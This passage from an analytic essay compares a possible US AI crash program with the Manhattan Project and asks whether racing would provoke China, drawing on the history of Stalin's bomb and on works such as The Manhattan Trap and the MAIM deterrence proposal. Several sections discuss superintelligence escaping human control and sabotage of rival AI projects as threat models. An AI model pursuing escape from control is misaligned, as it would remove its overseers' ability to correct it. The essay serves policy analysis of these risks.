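| Command | One senior official directs the work | Companies set their own goals | Reported for chip-making, not for AGI |

No single row is decisive. The travel advice fits a crash program, but it also fits a government that simply wants to protect trade secrets. Companies may stop publishing for commercial reasons, as most American ones have. The strongest sign of a crash program would be several changes at once, especially if rival companies gave up their chips and staff to a common project with no product to sell. Open releases from several competing companies would be stronger evidence against a crash program than any official denial, because publishing gives away the lead that such a program is meant to win.

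An American finding that China had no crash program would also go out of date faster than the Alsos finding about Germany did. At the end of 1944 Germany had no factories for bomb material and would have needed years to build them, so the Alsos finding was safe to rely on for the rest of the war. China already has companies with strong models, and its government could order them to combine their chips and researchers, so a finding that was correct when written might be wrong a few months later.

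## Can a crash program create the rival it fears?

If Chinese leaders could start a crash program within months, an American one might persuade them to do it. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other arms too. Critics of a national AI project fear that the United States will make China a rival in a race for AGI by treating it as one.

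Heisenberg told the German government in 1942 that the Americans were probably working on uranium, but it still did not start a bomb program. The Manhattan Project did help to produce a nuclear rival, but it was the Soviet Union, then an ally.

### How the Soviet Union reacted

Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics, which American physicists were withholding to keep their work secret from Germany. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. This account comes from a 1995 New York Review of Books review of *Stalin and the Bomb*, by the Stanford historian David Holloway. Haydn Belfield now recommends watching for the same kind of halt in publication to detect an AI race.

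His letter may not have made much difference by itself, because Soviet spies had already obtained the MAUD Committee's report, which said that a bomb was feasible. The report reached Moscow in October 1941. *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) explains that nobody acted on it because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin then received reports of German work on uranium as well, and on 28 September 1942 he signed an order to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Germany's uranium project, which was not building a bomb, had therefore helped to start a second country's atomic program.

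The physicist Igor Kurchatov ran the Soviet project with few people and very little uranium. By the summer of 1945, Klaus Fuchs had sent a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos, and Beria knew that the Americans planned a test in July. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on Holloway's book, reports that Soviet leaders still felt no urgency.

Hiroshima changed the Soviet leaders' minds about the bomb, and two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash program. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" and spare no expense, although the war had killed some 26 million Soviet citizens and ruined the west of the country. By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. The first Soviet bomb, which followed the American plutonium design, exploded on 29 August 1949.

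| Date | What Soviet leaders learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| October 1941 | British scientists thought a bomb feasible | Nothing |
| 1942 | Flerov suspected a secret American project; Germany was working on uranium | Stalin ordered a small research project |
| Spring and summer of 1945 | How the American bomb worked and roughly when the test would be | Beria and Kurchatov asked for 400 more laboratory staff |
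| August 1945 | An American bomb had destroyed Hiroshima | Stalin ordered a crash program |

Högselius and Klüppelberg give more weight to the spies in *Bomb Geographies*. Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build such a weapon in the foreseeable future, and the spies' reports led them to take their own physicists seriously. That helps to explain why Stalin began paying for research in 1942, but not why the project stayed small for three years. He paid for factories only after a rival's working weapon persuaded him to.

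### Would there have been a Soviet bomb anyway?

Holloway believes that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly. Before the German invasion stopped their work, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for one. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) called for military use of atomic energy eight months before the MAUD report reached Moscow. Stalin expected another world war within twenty or thirty years, and after 1945 he spent heavily on rockets, radar and jet engines to prepare for it. He would probably have wanted a bomb sooner or later.

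Without the Manhattan Project, the Soviet bomb might have come much later. There would have been no Hiroshima to respond to, and in May 1945 the Soviet project was still essentially laboratory work, with no reliable source of uranium. Khariton and another physicist, on a scientific mission to Germany, found about a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which Kurchatov estimated saved a year on the first reactor. Holloway does not say when a Soviet bomb would have come without the American one. His evidence supports the view that the Manhattan Project brought the Soviet bomb forward, probably by years, but did not create Stalin's wish for it.

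Defenders of the project can therefore argue that a Soviet bomb was coming and that the United States was better off having its own first. The American monopoly lasted four years and ensured that Stalin would not be the only one with the bomb, but it gave the United States less power over him than some had hoped. Stalin did not expect an American attack in the late 1940s, and he was determined to show that the bomb could not frighten him. Holloway thinks this determination made Stalin less willing to compromise. Stalin blockaded Berlin during the American monopoly.

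Greater openness might have eased the distrust. Holloway once shared Niels Bohr's hope that an early approach to Stalin could have led to international control, but his research led him to think Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway. He still believes Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the weapon at Potsdam in July 1945, as an advisory committee had recommended. Truman mentioned only a new weapon of unusual destructive force. For the next ten months the two governments held no talks on what the bomb meant for them.

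### How much provocation is too much

In the simple model of racing described earlier, a race that raised the chance of a serious rival program from 10 percent to 30 percent left the racing country worse off. With the same numbers, and counting the cost of the race, the country breaks even if racing raises that chance to about 23 percent. If an American race pushed the chance of a serious Chinese program above that level, the United States would do better not to race, even if racing carried no danger of its own.

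If the chance that the rival is already racing is above about 39 percent, however, provocation alone cannot make racing the worse choice in this model, even if it makes a rival program certain. The worry about creating a rival is therefore most serious when the rival is not yet racing. It would have been a weak reason to hold back against Stalin, who wanted a bomb and had a project to build one. How strong it is for China depends on disputed evidence about what Chinese leaders want.

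### *The Manhattan Trap*

The most systematic argument that an AI race defeats itself comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept two assumptions that advocates of a race need, and try to show that racing is a bad idea if both are true. In outline, they argue as follows:

1. The first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons.
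2. States understand this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. The advantage would have to come suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement.
4. A rival that saw it coming would therefore try to steal the technology or attack the project.
5. A sudden jump in ability would also leave developers very little time to learn how to control the system, and a race would leave them less.
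6. If they did control it, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over their own country too, which could end its democracy.
7. Both states would therefore do better by holding back, provided each could trust the other to do the same.

The fourth step is a dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can get into the project, China keeps pace, as the Soviet Union did with help from Fuchs. If security keeps them out, China has more reason to attack, and a project concentrated at one secure site is an easier target.

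Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not act against an American project. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then, they say, the United States has no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but it would be too big to hide. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but a race that close would leave no time for safety.

Someone can consistently favor a crash program before the rival has started racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded in 2024 that China was probably not yet convinced about AGI, but he wanted a lead anyway because he expected that to change. The plan is a gamble that China will be convinced too late to respond.

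The last step rests on a game with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by holding back if the other does too, which makes the game a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. If *x* is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10*x* and racing has one of 1 + *x*, so holding back is better whenever *x* is more than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect, because even modest confidence in the other side would be enough.

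That conclusion depends on racing alone being worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before holding back itself, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. An official who expects the United States to win without a war, keep control of the system and remain a democracy will not accept that racing alone is worth only 2. The game adds little for such an official, who first has to be persuaded of the dangers in steps four to six.

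Katzke and Futerman also describe how a rational government could end up racing. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But if the true chance that China would build one is 5 percent, the government has doubled its risk by misjudging China.

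They are optimistic about checking compliance because they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centers, which are visible in satellite images. But those images don't show what the chips inside are doing. They concede that compliance would be harder to check if developers spread the training over many sites or found more efficient methods.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a policy based on the likelihood that rivals would attack an AI Manhattan Project. Wang had earlier warned Congress that China was outspending the United States on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) rejects such a project because rivals could see it and would act against it. According to a passage quoted by Nolan (2025), in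 *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, the project rests on the assumption that rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide".

Hendrycks and colleagues call their alternative to a Manhattan Project for AI Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try. The Harris brothers wanted American agencies to sabotage Chinese work from the first day, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to be able to do the same to American work.

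Germany could not bomb Los Alamos, which was secret and far beyond the range of its aircraft, so American planners did not have to consider how Hitler would respond to their project. An American president who started a superintelligence project could not ignore China's response.

Barnett and Scher list the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the 1940s as a precedent for deterrence by sabotage, along with cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programs. But Germany was not building a bomb. This kind of deterrence has the same weakness as racing, because a government can act on mistaken intelligence and attack a program that does not exist. The Allies risked little by this mistake because they were already at war with Germany, but a mistaken attack on a Chinese or American data center could start a war between nuclear powers.

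Barnett and Scher think the arrangement could be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and is able to damage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that mutual threats would slow both sides down, whereas a race speeds them up. But they worry that if data centers become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which is much harder to carry out without starting a war.

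A threatened state might also not attack at all. The United States did not bomb Soviet nuclear plants between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic weapons. But its experts thought a Soviet bomb was years away, so its restraint is weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed a rival was months from victory.

### Three risks at once

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the United States might lose a race for superintelligence or provoke a war, both dangers familiar from past arms races. They also warned of a new danger, that the United States and its rival might both lose control of what they had built.

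In their account, the second danger could arise without anyone planning an attack. Nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, so each side might overrate its own strength. One side might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A weaker state that feared for its nuclear deterrent might let machines make launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would also raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which could already lead to war.

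Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would strike first. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they don't find this very reassuring, because leaders who don't believe in superintelligence will also dismiss the risk of losing control of it. They also think a government might risk nuclear war if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

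Their most practical proposal is to share research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Sharing safety research makes sense whether or not China is racing, although governments would have to separate that research from work that makes models more powerful.

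They warn that American talk of a race could "goad Beijing into a contest". They present this as a future danger and believe that only Washington is promoting the idea of a race so far.

### Do predictions of a race help to start one?

The political writer Richard Hanania made a similar charge against Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He feared that American officials would come to see AI mainly as a matter of national security, and that Chinese officials would then copy them. He was not much worried that Xi Jinping would read *Situational Awareness* itself.

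Hanania argues that governments often look to their peers to decide what matters, instead of working out what would serve them best. He points out that China took communism from the West, and that Western alarm about population growth inspired its one-child policy. His best example is genetic engineering. Some Americans predicted that China would breed a generation of geniuses, but when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, a court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania thinks China has no crash program for genetic enhancement because no other country has one. He believes China would probably have started one if Western governments had spent twenty years calling genetic enhancement a security issue.

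These examples show that Western ideas can influence Chinese policy, but they are mostly about ideology and social policy. Governments may rely less on foreign opinion when they judge a possible weapon. Soviet physicists were interested in a bomb before they knew of any American plan to build one.

Other critics object to Aschenbrenner's claim that he was only describing what would happen. By his own account, the last stages before superintelligence would cost trillions of dollars. If only a frightened government would pay that much, an essay that frightens the government helps bring about the project it predicts. Without the fear, AGI might take much longer, leaving more time for safety research or an agreement with China. This argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because private investors have proved willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

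Aschenbrenner acknowledged the problem in a podcast interview, calling it a difficult trade-off and saying he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read him. His main reply is that China will react to the technology itself. In the passage Hanania quotes, he expects dramatic yearly progress, soaring revenues and trillion-dollar data centers to alert Beijing as well as Washington. Hanania answers that if superintelligence is only a few years away, Chinese leaders may not notice in time, so Americans should improve security without drawing attention.

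The Soviet record supports Aschenbrenner on this point. Stalin had excellent information about the American project for years and gave his own a low priority until he saw what the bomb could do. But a crash program could still be partly to blame, because if the technology itself alarms a rival, producing it sooner will also alarm the rival sooner.

### What China has reacted to

The clearest Chinese reaction to American policy so far concerns chips. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years, but its secret effort in Shenzhen to copy ASML's most advanced machines goes well beyond ordinary industrial policy. This looks like a security dilemma. Washington restricted chips partly to protect its lead in AI, and Beijing responded with a crash program that could eventually end that lead. The restrictions gave urgency to an ambition they probably did not create, much as Hiroshima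 gave urgency to Stalin's existing bomb project.

American talk about AGI shows less sign of having had a similar effect. Xi was still stressing practical uses of AI five months after the Commission called for its Manhattan Project, and the Five-Year Plan that followed Trump's Genesis Mission order kept that priority. In Beijing, Li Yan responded to the order by dismissing its Manhattan Project label as a slogan. These public statements do not rule out a secret change of course, but they are consistent with China having so far responded more to American restrictions than to rhetoric.

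Hiroshima prompted Stalin to start a crash program. The equivalent for Chinese leaders would probably be an American AI system that did something of obvious military importance. A private company could build such a system, so if Chinese leaders respond to results, as Stalin did, they could start a crash program even if Washington never did.
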